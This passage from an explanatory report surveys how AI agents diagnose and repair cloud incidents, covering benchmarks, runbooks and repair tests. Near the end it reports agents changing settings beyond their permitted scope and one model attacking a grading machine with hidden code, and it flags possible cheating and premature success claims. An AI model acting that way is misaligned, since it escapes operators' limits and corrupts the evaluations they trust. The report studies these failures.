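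Adding past investigations to the prompt helped less reliably. With three successful investigations of similar symptoms, average accuracy for three models rose from 70% to 79% on OnlineBoutique but fell from 58% to 56% on TrainTicket. Similar symptoms can have different causes, so an earlier success may lead the agent to skip a check that the new incident needs.

Agents on other benchmarks also sometimes give correct answers without the evidence to support them. OpenRCA 2.0, a 2026 successor to OpenRCA, also checks the path from the cause to the symptoms. Lu and colleagues report that 76.0% of agents identified a correct service but only 61.5% followed a verified path. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for faults in data systems, notes that researchers have found similar lucky successes among coding agents.

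Lu and colleagues compared the links between services in each agent's report with the links along which the fault had spread. Their score is twice the number of correct links, divided by the number of reported links plus the number of true ones. If a fault spread along three links and the agent reported three, two of them correct, the agent would score 4/6, or 0.67.

That is also the best average any agent reached on the cases it diagnosed correctly. Replacing Qwen with Sonnet, a stronger model, improved accuracy by 10.8 percentage points but hardly changed this score, which went from 0.66 to 0.67. Sonnet found the faulty service more often, but its correct diagnoses explained how the fault had spread no better than Qwen's did.

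### How diagnoses go wrong

Riddell and colleagues simplified the task to study reasoning errors. They gave each model ready-made alerts and a map of the system, so it did not have to search raw telemetry, and ran 48,000 simulated failures. They tested six open models that a company could run itself, such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3, which are now old. Even with three guesses, the best rate of finding the true cause was 36% on one dataset and 9% on the other.

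The researchers defined 16 types of reasoning failure and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 investigations. Two of the researchers checked 30 of its reports and largely agreed with them. The types fall into three groups:

- **General errors** include fabricating evidence, relying on weak evidence, getting the order of events wrong, claiming an unsupported causal link, contradicting oneself and anchoring, which means settling on one hypothesis too early.
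- **Diagnostic errors** include misreading a metric, blaming the component that reports a symptom, blaming one copy of a service without evidence against that copy, and choosing evidence arbitrarily.
- **Procedural errors** include ignoring later evidence, treating an imagined tool result as real, speculating at length and repeating steps without progress.

The University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis* found that the most common reasoning failures were fabricated evidence and insufficient evidence. Riddell and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 failures per investigation when the model answered in a single pass and 5.1 when it worked step by step with tools.

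Other failures best predicted a wrong answer. Anchoring, repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence and failure to revise a belief were each associated with a drop in accuracy of at least 15 percentage points. This does not prove that they caused the wrong answers, since a difficult incident could produce both. Weak evidence was sometimes associated with correct answers, probably because the models had to supply three hypotheses and often had good evidence for only one.

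More data did not always help these models either. Removing metrics made them worse at locating the fault, and removing logs made them worse at identifying its type, but removing trace alerts often improved the results. There were many trace alerts, and models tended to focus on calls between services and overlook other connections, such as two services running on the same machine.

Lu and colleagues report error frequencies for newer models. They examined all 154 wrong diagnoses that ThinkDepth.ai made on RCABench, 50 with Sonnet 4.6 and 104 with Qwen3.5-Plus. One diagnosis could contain several errors.

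| Error in a wrong diagnosis | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Misread what a signal meant, such as confusing caller and callee | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Reported a type of failure outside the permitted list | 82.0% | 20.2% |
| Did not test a claimed link between services | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| Treated the loudest anomaly as the cause | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Did not check the resources of a specific component | 34.0% | 63.5% |
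| Took silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Kept an early hypothesis despite conflicting evidence | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| Made no comparison with a healthy period | 26.0% | 51.9% |

These are shares of wrong diagnoses, and Sonnet made fewer than half as many as Qwen. When Qwen failed, it had often not collected the decisive evidence, while Sonnet was more likely to have misinterpreted what it found. Treating missing data as a sign of health is an error similar to dismissing security alerts after searches find nothing.

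Investigations that reached the wrong conclusion also tended to be longer. With Qwen, ThinkDepth.ai averaged 50.7 rounds of queries when it was wrong and 43.1 when it was right. An engineer could treat an unusually long investigation as a mild warning sign, although difficult incidents would take longer anyway.

The researchers used their list of errors to design checks for the agent. Before the agent starts, it receives an overview of the available data and a reminder of the evidence that investigations often miss. Before it reports a cause, it must reconcile its answer with what it found. With these checks, accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of agent, model and dataset, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. In one test of 400 incidents, repeated five times, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5%.

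This seems to contradict the security test by Tsegai and colleagues, in which agents became less accurate when they reviewed their own decisions. The results probably differ because Lu and colleagues' checks direct the agent to specific missing evidence, whereas a general request to reconsider may only prompt it to change its mind. The checks did not significantly reduce how often agents misread signals, so they seem to help agents collect evidence more than interpret it.

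### Models and engineers on real incidents

Artificial Analysis and IBM, Wang and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues report no results for engineers working on the same cases, so their scores don't show whether a model is better than the person on call. In the Adobe study, the agent was slightly more accurate than the engineers, but the comparison is not direct because the engineers had worked on earlier alerts.

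Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, draws on experience in the 2026 conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* to describe Claude as far better than people at gathering evidence but unreliable at working out what the evidence means. In one incident, server programs were crashing and Palcuie was reading the logs by hand. A newer colleague with no on-call training gave the logs to Claude, which found the failing line of code before Palcuie had finished two pages.

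Claude also found something that Palcuie would have missed. On New Year's Eve, requests to Claude Opus 4.5 began failing with internal server errors. Claude traced the errors to the code that processes images and found that it had been live for weeks without causing the problem. Claude read several of the failed requests and noticed they contained exactly 22 images.

About 200 accounts were sending such requests, and all of them had started that night. Claude then checked when the accounts had been created and found roughly 4,000 with the same email provider and naming pattern. The other 3,800 had sent no requests. Claude concluded this was coordinated fraud. Palcuie would have reported an ordinary bug to the team that runs the API, without calling in the account-abuse team.

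The error Palcuie describes happened repeatedly. While a language model generates text, its servers cache intermediate results for the words they have already processed. If they lose this cache, they have to reprocess many prompts, which takes a lot of computing power. On the graphs, requests roughly double just as errors appear.

Each time, the lost cache was producing the extra work, and engineers needed to find out what had happened to it and restore it if they could. Claude instead concluded that more requests had come in and that Anthropic needed more servers. Palcuie corrected Claude six or seven times. A note in Claude's standing instructions can prevent this mistake, but Palcuie expects the model to keep confusing correlation with causation in situations that no note covers.

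## Can a model choose the right runbook or repair?

A correct diagnosis still leaves the engineer with a choice of repairs. In the checkout incident, three repairs were plausible, but only the rollback removed the cause. A model can retrieve an existing runbook, follow its steps, or compose a new repair if no runbook fits. Retrieval fails if the model picks a runbook for a different problem. An agent that follows the right runbook perfectly can still do harm if the runbook is out of date. A newly composed repair is risky because nobody has tried it.

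### Retrieving a runbook

Finding the right runbook often doesn't require a model, because an alert can link to it. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes a team at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that requires such a link for every automated alarm. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, incidents reported by monitoring software ended sooner than those reported by people, partly because the automatic reports often linked to a guide.

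When a customer describes a problem in their own words, someone has to search for the right runbook. The AWS team's agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, always searched the runbooks before using other tools. The search software splits the runbooks into passages and converts each passage and the agent's query into lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the software can return five passages that closely match the query. The agent posted its first comment on a ticket after a median of 36 seconds.

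A runbook worded like an incident report may address a different cause. In one incident, caused by a faulty internal library that no runbook covered, the agent retrieved a loosely related runbook about dependency problems. The engineer resolved the incident by intuition and wrote a new runbook afterwards. D'Antonio and Xie do not report how often the agent retrieved the wrong runbook.

### Following a written guide

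Engineers write guides for colleagues who can fill in the gaps, which makes the guides hard for software to follow. *Nissist* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early Microsoft system that used a language model to break guides into small linked records. Each record contained a step's purpose, the action to take, and links from the possible results to the purpose of the next step.

For example, an engineer might report that one service had lost its connection to another. Nissist retrieved the record with the closest purpose, put the service names into its query and ran it. If the network readings were mostly zero, the record linked to a check of whether other groups of machines had the same problem. The next record could come from a different guide. If no record matched, Nissist handed over to the engineer. In a test with 20 engineers, Nissist resolved 77% of simple cases and 53%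 of hard ones without human intervention. These rates are very uncertain because the test used only five incidents.

Mao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *StepFly*, describe a later Microsoft system. One of its guides deals with a drop in a service's availability:

1. Search the logs for the most common error. The query is 51 lines long and needs 11 values from the incident report.
2. Check whether the error is a known one. If it is, stop.
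3. Look for a deployment in progress and find out what code it changed. If the error comes from a recently changed file, recommend a rollback.
4. Compare the service's availability with that of a service it depends on. If the two are strongly correlated, transfer the incident to the other team. Otherwise, call an engineer.

StepFly does much of its work before an incident. A language model marks unclear instructions in a guide so that engineers can rewrite them. It then turns the guide into a graph in which arrows connect each step to possible next steps, often with a condition attached. The guide's author reviews the graph because the model gets some of it wrong. In one test, about 8% of the conditions did not match those engineers approved.

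The model also turns each long query into a small function with parameters for the values that change. During an incident, an agent supplies only those values, such as the region and start time, so it cannot introduce a mistake into the rest of the query.

Ordinary code then selects the next step. It labels each arrow unknown, enabled or disabled. If step 3 finds no deployment in progress, the code disables the arrow to the check for code changes and enables the one to step 4. A step can start when none of its incoming arrows is unknown and at least one is enabled. The code starts a separate agent for each step and restricts it to that step.

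Steps that don't depend on each other can run at the same time. About 73% of past incidents that used the availability guide came from another service, which an engineer following the steps in order would discover only at the end. Running independent steps together cut the time for seven guides by 33% to 71%.

Mao and colleagues tested StepFly on 80 real incidents with 15 guides. A run counted as successful only if both the path through the guide and the conclusion were correct. With GPT-4.1, StepFly succeeded in 94% of runs, compared with 71% for an agent that chose its own next step and 80% for another agent framework. The query functions raised the success rate from 74% to 84% with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 92% to 94% with GPT-4.1.

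Experienced engineers had thoroughly revised all 15 guides before the test, and the system started with the guide for the incident. The 94% therefore measures how well StepFly follows a good guide already matched to the problem. Microsoft also runs a prototype that more than 70 teams use. Mao and colleagues report that it reduced the median time to mitigation by about 34%, but they do not explain how they made the comparison. The system mainly reads data, and engineers review its conclusions before making any repair.

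*Flow-of-Action* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a whole procedure into code during the incident. The system first compares the fault with the names of its stored procedures and discards weak matches. If nothing is left, a language model writes a new procedure, using existing ones as examples. The model then converts the matched or new procedure into a program that runs all the steps in one go. If the program fails, the model rewrites it. The system compares the results with past incidents to suggest a more specific fault, then repeats the process. For example, it might start with network problems in general and then check whether some machines can no longer reach each other.

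Pei and colleagues injected 90 faults into OnlineBoutique, the demonstration shop from the diagnosis tests. Their score averages how well a system locates the fault and how well it names the fault's type, with a small deduction for wrong answers. With GPT-4 Turbo, Flow-of-Action scored 64.0% and a general agent 35.5%.

The stored procedures accounted for much of this advantage. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, removing the procedures and the instructions for using them reduced the score from 54.1% to 15.4%. Removing only the instructions reduced it to 27.5%, so the model also needed to be told how to use the procedures. Current models probably depend less on such help. These scores measure only diagnosis, since the system did not have to choose a repair.

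### Learning the steps from past incidents

Engineers often solve problems in ways that guides don't document. *SuperDRI* (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that learns from records of how engineers handled past cloud database incidents. The records include the engineers' notes, their queries, the results and the final resolution.

Several agents extract problems and actions from these records and connect them in a graph. An arrow can mean that one problem causes another, that an action resolves a problem, or that one action leads to the next. The system merges different descriptions of the same problem or action, so a new incident can add to the existing graph. More than 1,300 incidents from one year produced a graph with over 10,000 points. Between 80% and 90% of the actions are diagnostic queries, and the rest include actions such as restarting a service.

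During a new incident, an agent searches the graph for similar situations and selects the most promising actions. A second agent writes the queries, using past queries as examples, and runs them with read-only commands. It summarises the results for the first agent, which decides what to look at next. If none of the actions seems suitable, the system searches another part of the graph. Engineers can correct the graph, which affects later runs.

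Zhu and colleagues report that the agent reached a mitigation in more than 90% of 61 incidents kept out of the graph. On average, 2.39 of its actions per incident matched experts' actions. Since the system mainly reads data, reaching a mitigation does not mean the agent repaired anything. The number of matching actions is hard to interpret without knowing how many actions the experts took.

A graph like this can capture knowledge that nobody has written down, but it can also preserve habits that no longer work. If engineers restarted a service every week until someone fixed a memory leak, the records would contain many restarts that seemed to succeed. Zhu and colleagues partly address this problem by letting engineers edit the graph.

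### When the guide is stale or missing

Faulty guides are common even at large companies. Microsoft's engineers maintain more than 50,000 troubleshooting guides, according to *FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026). In an internal study, the most common problems were missing information (32%), broken links (13%) and incorrect instructions (11%). Mao and colleagues examined 92 frequently used guides and found that unclear or imprecise instructions made up 37% of the problems. Another 27% concerned database queries, often because the author had left a fixed value, such as a time range, in the query.

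An agent that follows instructions closely will also follow outdated ones. Suppose the online shop's runbook was written when the normal pool limit was 100 connections, and included a step to restore that value. An agent could carry out every step correctly and leave the service with half of the 200 connections it now has. An engineer who knew about the later increase would probably notice that the runbook's value was out of date.

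Stale guides can also mislead an agent without producing an obvious error. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which deals with customer documentation, describes how code and documentation gradually diverge until an agent gives a wrong answer that nobody questions. At AWS, the agent suggested that a runbook include a check of a log file that did not exist in that system. The agent had generalised from another service's runbook, and a reviewer rejected the change.

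The AWS team used a second agent to keep the runbooks up to date. When a ticket closed, it compared the first agent's advice with what the engineers had done and suggested additions to the runbook. People wrote and approved the changes. D'Antonio and Xie advise against letting an agent read its own feedback, because that feedback can reinforce a bad solution. Somarouthu's team at Amazon had a similar problem when its agent relied on badly recorded lessons.

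The study covered 232 tickets over 17 weeks. The agent's effect on resolution times is unclear because the weekly average for alarm tickets ranged from under one day to nearly 13 days, and no comparable team worked without the agent. Engineers made fewer runbook changes per ticket in the weeks with the most incidents.

In *Operational Runbooks as Living Documents*, D'Antonio, Xie and Guo (2026) report a follow-up study in which the collection grew from 57 to 78 documents. Words that signal uncertainty, such as "may" and "likely", became 9.7% more frequent relative to text length, while the share of direct commands fell by 23.2%. The researchers do not consider either change a loss of quality, since a warning that something "may" fail can be accurate. But vaguer instructions could be harder for an agent to follow, and the team had no automatic way to remove obsolete advice.

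Models can also write guides for problems that have none. FixItFlow generates them from engineers' comments on past incidents and copies every command verbatim, so the model cannot invent one. A copied command may still be wrong for the next incident. Of 26 engineers who reviewed generated guides, 42% rated their accuracy positively and 23% their completeness. Thirteen also answered whether they would adopt a guide after minor edits, and their average score of 0.23 suggests that only three said yes.

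Good guides seem to help people. An and colleagues studied about 1,000 serious incidents at Microsoft and found that mitigation took 60% less time on average when a guide existed. However, engineers tend to write guides for problems they have seen before, which are probably easier to fix anyway, so the figure doesn't show how much time a new guide would save.

### Choosing a repair from a list

A team can make the choice easier by giving the model a short list of possible repairs. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in R2Act, a framework for testing whether a model can turn a diagnosis into a suitable repair.

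The researchers ran OnlineBoutique on Kubernetes and injected eight types of fault into six of its services. They recorded logs, metrics and system state before, during and after each fault. After discarding incomplete or unstable runs, they had 302 incidents, averaging about 41,700 log entries each.

For each incident, the model must name the faulty service, the type of fault and a repair plan. The plan consists of an operation, a target service and any other details the operation needs. R2Act calls the permitted combinations the action space.

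| Operation | Faults it repairs in the test | Details the plan needs |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a service | Failed service copy, network delay | Service |
| Add copies | Overloaded processor | Service and number of copies |
| Raise the memory limit | Memory shortage | Service and new limit |
| Roll back configuration | Failed or aborted web requests | Affected route or part of the configuration |
| Repair name resolution | Two types of DNS fault | The connection whose name lookup fails |

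The list also includes rolling back a deployment and doing nothing, but neither is the right answer to any of the 302 incidents.

Each incident comes with a set of valid plans, P⁺, and a set of invalid ones, P⁻. The invalid plans represent likely mistakes, such as restarting the wrong service. If A is the action space for the incident, a proposed plan p is valid when:

p ∈ P⁺ and p ∉ P⁻ and p ∈ A

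A plan passes only if it matches a known valid plan, does not appear among the invalid ones, and uses a permitted operation and target. A plan with the right operation fails if it lacks a required detail.

The researchers also calculated how often a model chose an invalid plan after a correct diagnosis:

E = Pr(plan invalid | service and fault type both correct)

E is the share of correct diagnoses that led to an invalid plan, so it separates mistakes in choosing a repair from mistakes in diagnosis. For example, GLM identified both the service and the fault type in 301 of the 302 incidents, but its E was 39.5%, which means about 119 of those 301 diagnoses led to an invalid plan.

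Qi and colleagues tested five language models with retrieval, which adds relevant reference material to the prompt. The last column below is derived from the published results and excludes the two types of DNS fault.

| Model with retrieval | Correct service | Valid plan | E | Valid plan, excluding DNS faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 99.7% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 88% |
| DeepSeek | 91.4% | 53.0% | 43.5% | 78% |
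| Kimi | 99.0% | 51.7% | 47.8% | 76% |
| Qwen | 99.0% | 48.3% | 50.0% | 71% |
| MiniMax | 98.3% | 36.8% | 62.0% | 54% |

Even the best model chose an invalid plan for two in five incidents it had diagnosed correctly. Retrieval helped considerably. Without retrieval or worked examples, GLM identified the service just as often but chose a valid plan in only 31.5% of cases.

Giving the models more telemetry did not reliably produce more valid plans. In a separate comparison, adding Kubernetes events, metrics and system state to the logs raised Qwen's share of valid plans from 32% to 48%, but GLM's share stayed at 62% and Kimi's fell slightly.

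The models usually chose a valid plan for faults that call for a routine repair. All five did so for every overloaded processor and for at least 92% of failed service copies and network delays. But the share of valid plans was lower for memory shortages, at 29% to 65%, and for failed web requests, at 15% to 75%.

### Why a restart does not repair name resolution

The domain name system (DNS) faults show how a correct diagnosis can suggest the wrong repair. Services find each other by name, and DNS translates each name into a network address. In one incident, the researchers made name lookups fail for OnlineBoutique's cart service, so it could no longer find another service it needed.

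The correct diagnosis is a DNS fault affecting the cart service. Restarting that service, which the diagnosis might suggest, would not fix the fault because the injected DNS rule would stay in place. Kubernetes would start a new copy with the same code and settings, and that copy would look up the same name and get the same error. Any additional copies would have the same problem. A valid plan has to repair name resolution and specify which connection is failing.

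None of the five models produced a valid plan for any of the 96 DNS incidents, although they identified the affected service in 88% to 100% of them. These incidents account for 480 of the models' 755 invalid plans (64%), so the overall results depend heavily on how many DNS faults the researchers included.

The models sometimes chose the right operation for these DNS faults. DeepSeek named a valid operation in about 253 of the 302 incidents. Only 206 incidents had other types of fault, so at least 47 of the 253 must have been DNS incidents. DeepSeek still failed in all of them. Qi and colleagues explain that Qwen's DNS plans often left out the required connection. An engineer could perhaps have added it quickly, but software that executes the plan would need it from the start.

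Across all fault types, 68% of the invalid plans named the wrong operation. Another 30% named a plausible operation but did not form a valid plan. Only about 1% had the wrong target.

### What a fault label leaves out

The researchers also tested how well a fixed rule could choose an operation from a correct diagnosis, without a model. The rule was given the true service and fault type for every incident and looked up the matching operation. For example, it chose more copies of the service for an overloaded processor and a higher memory limit for a memory shortage. It filled in the other details from the options permitted for that incident.

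This rule produced a valid plan in 59.9% of cases, almost the same as GLM's 60.3%. Since GLM had diagnosed nearly every incident correctly, it chose repairs about as well as a lookup table given the right labels. The rule resembles the simplest kind of automated runbook, which Tian and colleagues also used as a baseline in *SRE-Marathon*.

Qi and colleagues conclude that a repair needs more information than the service and fault type. For example, "web request error in the checkout service" does not identify which route to roll back, and "memory shortage" does not specify how much memory to add. Similarly, the agent correctly diagnosed the login service's wrong database port, but its diagnosis did not include the right one.

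The rule may account for some of the failures. It restarts the dependency for DNS faults, whereas the valid plan in the researchers' own example repairs name resolution. A better rule might have scored well above 59.9% with the same labels. The result therefore supports the idea that labels leave out important details, but does not show that 40% of repairs need information beyond the label.

E also depends on which incidents a method diagnoses correctly. A simple statistical classifier identified both the service and the fault type in only 43% of incidents, but the fixed rule produced a valid plan from 83% of those diagnoses. The classifier probably recognised mostly faults with simple repairs, so its low E of 17% does not mean it chooses repairs better than GLM.

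### Testing the plans on a running system

A plan that matches a label might still fail in practice, so the researchers injected all 302 faults again, carried out Qwen's proposed repairs, and checked whether the system was healthy within 75 seconds. The service recovered in all 146 cases where Qwen's plan was valid.

This supports the labels for valid plans but doesn't test those for invalid ones. The researchers counted a recovery only if they had already classified the plan as valid. If one of the other 156 plans restored the service in an unexpected way, it still counted as a failure.

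Such unexpected recoveries are plausible because the researchers derived the valid plans mainly from the faults they had injected. Engineers often restore a service without removing the cause, for example by moving traffic elsewhere, but the list contains no such operation. A restart can also fix some DNS problems, such as when a program keeps using an outdated address. The test may therefore underestimate how often a model's proposal would help in production.

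In other respects, production is probably harder than the test. OnlineBoutique is a small demonstration application, each incident has one known fault, and the model chooses from seven operations. No incident requires undoing a deployment, even though faulty releases are a common cause of real outages. In production, a company's rules can also forbid a repair that would technically work.

The tests also included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A stronger model might include the missing connection, and a prompt that explicitly asked for it might also help. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to what the best current models can do. The distinction between diagnosis and repair still matters for any model, though. A team can measure E on its own past incidents, but its engineers must first list every acceptable repair for each incident, including temporary ones.

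A team can also reduce the number of incomplete plans by listing the details each operation requires. If a plan to repair name resolution does not identify the failing connection, software can return it to the model before an engineer sees it. As a safeguard, software can also reject any operation that is not on the list.

### Composing a new repair

Without a list to choose from, the model has to write the repair itself. *MicroRemed* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models a correct report naming the faulty service and the type of fault, then requiring each to write a script for Ansible, a tool that carries out administrative tasks on servers. Such a script might check the processor load, start more copies of a service if the load exceeds 80%, and then notify the monitoring system.

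The benchmark injects seven types of fault into three applications, runs the model's repair script and checks whether the fault is gone. Qwen3-Plus repaired 30.3% of the faults when it had to write the script in one attempt. It repaired 38.9% when it could inspect the system first and try again after a failure. These results come from 2025 models, so newer ones may do considerably better.

The scores in *MicroRemed* are not directly comparable with R2Act's, because the faults and the rules for success differ. But the models in *MicroRemed* already had the correct diagnosis, so diagnostic mistakes cannot explain their failures. They had to choose a repair, work out its details and write a script that would run.

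Training a model specifically for this task seems to help. In *E2E-REME*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a model on experts' repairs, let it practise on simulated failures, and then used feedback from repairs on running systems. They report that its average accuracy was up to 49% higher than that of nine general-purpose models. The training and testing used similar environments, so a company with different software might see less benefit.

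Retries are also riskier in production than in a benchmark. *MicroRemed* restores the application after each test, but a failed script could leave a real service in a worse state for the next attempt. The benchmark also checks only whether the injected fault is gone. For an overloaded processor in one service, it checks that service's processor but not whether the script has broken something else.

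## What happens when agents carry out the repair themselves?

An agent with write access can act on its diagnosis immediately and try another repair if the first fails. It also has to decide when the incident is over. In the checkout incident, it would have to roll back the configuration and wait for the backlog of orders to drain, without breaking anything else.

Researchers test agents' repairs by breaking a live copy of an application, letting an agent change it, and then measuring the system's state. Across tests from 2026, the best agent's success rate ranges from 18% to 100%. Newer models explain part of that range, but the tests also use different faults and different definitions of a repair.

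### One fault at a time

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 problems on demonstration applications that run on Kubernetes and receive simulated user traffic. In one problem, a service in a demonstration social network is configured with the wrong network port. The agent can query metrics, logs and traces, and run any command in Kubernetes' standard command-line tool. It has 30 minutes to submit a diagnosis in words and then report that it has finished the repair.

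A language model grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent named the right component and avoided blaming healthy ones. The agent needs at least seven favourable answers to pass. In a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's verdict matched a human expert's in 95. Ordinary code grades the repair by checking that the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

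The researchers ran each agent three times on every problem, with and without "noise", meaning brief disturbances that were unrelated to the fault and resolved themselves, such as a service copy that crashed and restarted. Two disturbances began every five minutes, and each lasted two minutes.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, without → with noise | Successful repair, without → with noise | Both in one run, without → with noise |
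|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% | 60.7% → 53.7% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 61.1% | 54.8% → 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 63.7% → 61.9% | 53.3% → 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% → 38.1% | 40.4% → 41.9% | 27.4% → 26.7% |

Noise reduced diagnostic accuracy by about ten percentage points for the three stronger combinations. It had little effect on repairs, except for Stratus with Sonnet. Stratus is an operations agent that can undo a failed repair and try again. All the agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, which was sometimes noise. In several runs, an agent disregarded evidence of the real fault because it did not fit the anomaly the agent was already pursuing.

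Agents that misdiagnosed a fault still repaired it in 22% to 62% of runs, depending on the agent and the noise, compared with 68% to 89% after a correct diagnosis. Sometimes the agent recognised a symptom and applied a common remedy that happened to work. In other runs, it noticed that the failure persisted and formed a new hypothesis. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. In production, each extra attempt would be another change to a live service, but the success rate does not reflect those changes.

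Thirteen of the problems involve kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked. Claude Code diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems taken from older benchmarks, but only 28.2% of these 13. For Stratus with Sonnet, the figure fell from 63.7% to 17.9%.

In one of these problems, a service waits only 50 milliseconds for a reply and retries up to 30 times. A brief processor slowdown makes every request time out, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the slowdown ends, which engineers call a metastable failure. Agents usually found the faulty settings in such problems, but none also recognised how a resource limit contributed. In another problem, a disk returned occasional read errors. The agents blamed the application's error handling and never examined the disk.

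The results for these 13 problems are rough, since each agent had only 39 runs in each condition. Claude Code did better on them with noise, at 48.7%, than without it. Noise is unlikely to have helped, so chance probably explains much of that difference.

### A perfect score on 17 faults

Newer models do much better on SREGym-Lite, a smaller, curated version of the benchmark. It contains 17 faults, and an agent succeeds only if it identifies the cause and repairs the live system in the same run. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cognition's incident agent scored 100% with both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

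Cognition sells this agent and ran the evaluation itself, but the benchmark's public leaderboard also lists a competing agent, CloudThinker, at 100% with GPT-6 Astra. The best published score for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, was 76.5%, or 13 of the 17 faults, and Claude Sonnet 5 had reached 45.1%. These scores come from different agents as well as different models, so they do not measure the models' progress alone.

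A set of 17 faults is too small to show that an agent is nearly perfect. An agent that repairs 84% of such faults on average would still repair all 17 about one time in 20. The set also seems to have changed recently, since *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) described it as having 21 faults in September.

Rachleff and colleagues acknowledge that production systems are harder because they include old software and huge amounts of telemetry. They write that agents still stop at the first plausible cause until an engineer tells them to look further. Devin Oncall therefore has a second agent that reviews the first agent's reasoning as the first agent works. For example, the reviewer may object if the first agent blames a recent deployment without showing how it caused the failure.

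Cognition also reports that Devin handled half of the incidents at one customer, AngelList, from start to finish. That suggests agents already carry out some repairs in production, but the figure does not show how often a repair failed or caused another problem.

### When recovery is not enough

Incident-Arena applies a stricter test to repairs. Fu and colleagues wrote 20 tasks for three applications. Thirteen tasks use a workplace chat system that the researchers built. The other seven use real open-source products, with six on the business software Frappe and one on the shop software Saleor. The agents have narrower permissions than in SREGym and an hour to finish. When an agent says it is done or runs out of time, two sets of automatic checks begin.

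The *outcome gate* measures whether the service has recovered. Simulated users keep sending requests for three minutes, while the software compares the error rate, response times and share of successful requests with those of a healthy system.

The *safety gate* tests whether the repair lasts and whether the agent caused other problems. The software restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, then checks that the repair held. It also checks that the agent changed only permitted settings and left protected data and safeguards intact. For example, deleting every waiting message would clear a backlog quickly but fail this gate.

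In the checkout incident, an agent might raise the connection limit in the running program without changing the saved configuration. Payments would recover, so the repair would pass the outcome gate. But it would fail the safety gate because the next restart would bring back the limit of 20.

An agent passes a task only if it passes both gates. The researchers confirmed that a scripted repair passes every task and that doing nothing fails every task. They then tested ten models three times on each task at every available reasoning setting, for a total of 3,000 trials.

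The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting, passed 64.3% of its trials. Averaged over all settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, while the other eight models passed between 26% and 44%.

Across all models, 1,139 trials passed both the outcome gate and the safety gate, and another 990 passed the outcome gate but failed the safety gate. The success rate was 38%, but it would have been 71% if the test had checked only for recovery.

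The paper's figures are not fully consistent. The best configuration scores 60% in the task-by-task results, and one analysis counts 1,948 failures although the gate results imply 1,861. The exact shares are therefore less certain than the general pattern.

Average scores also hide large differences between tasks. On one task, GPT-6 Astra passed 14 of 15 trials and Opus 5.5 passed four. On another, Opus passed 13 and Astra none. Fu and colleagues used each task's pass rate to calculate how likely a model was to pass the same task five times in a row. GPT-6 Astra averaged 33%, compared with 59% for a single attempt.

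### Changes outside the permitted scope

In 448 failures, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit. The researchers had detailed records for 439 of these.

| What the agent changed | Failures |
|---|---|
| A setting in a different part of the system from the fault | 261 |
| A neighbouring setting in the right part of the system | 70 |
| The right setting, but beyond its permitted limit | 57 |
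| A protected setting of the database server | 51 |

Agents could not see the checks, so some of these changes may reflect poor judgement more than disobedience. Other research has found that coding agents often overstep when their instructions are vague. Incident-Arena's permissions, though narrow, also allowed these changes, so they were still broader than the repairs required.

In an earlier version of the tasks, the researchers had left out some information about what the agent should submit, and Claude Opus 5 attacked the machine that did the grading. It sent the machine a message containing hidden code, which the machine ran automatically. The researchers attribute this to a badly constructed environment.

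Four models also checked the final trials for cheating, but their judgments differed too much to give a reliable rate. Of the trials all four judged, Opus 5 flagged 15% as suspicious or worse and GPT-6 Astra flagged 68%.

### Declaring success too early

Agents often failed even when they made all the right changes. Each task has a reference repair of a few specific actions. Of 2,967 trials with usable records, 1,638 included every action in the reference repair, but only 966 of these (59%) passed. Across the trials, agents usually found the repair early, with the first correct action coming after a median of 3.3 minutes and the others tending to follow almost immediately.

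In 340 of the 672 failures, the agent failed only the outcome gate. Sometimes it had declared success while a backlog was still draining or a service was still restarting. More often the fault had left damage, such as duplicate records, which the agent also needed to clean up.

Another 329 failed a safety check, often because the agent made a further change. In 145 trials, the agent moved a scheduled maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe. In 38, it fixed the size of a connection pool and then raised it above the permitted maximum. Agents that made no further changes after completing the reference repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that made more changes.

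Agents that declared success soon after the repair also did better. They passed 72% of trials when they declared within two minutes of their last correct action, but only 19% when they took ten minutes or more. Agents probably take longer when they can see that something is still wrong, and they may then make further mistakes. Stopping too early could therefore still be a common mistake.

Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern within 11 of the 12 tasks that had enough data, so task difficulty does not explain it, though a run can still go badly on an easy task. The result suggests that an agent should wait and watch after a repair, and make more changes only if the evidence shows they are needed. It is not a reason to make agents declare success sooner.

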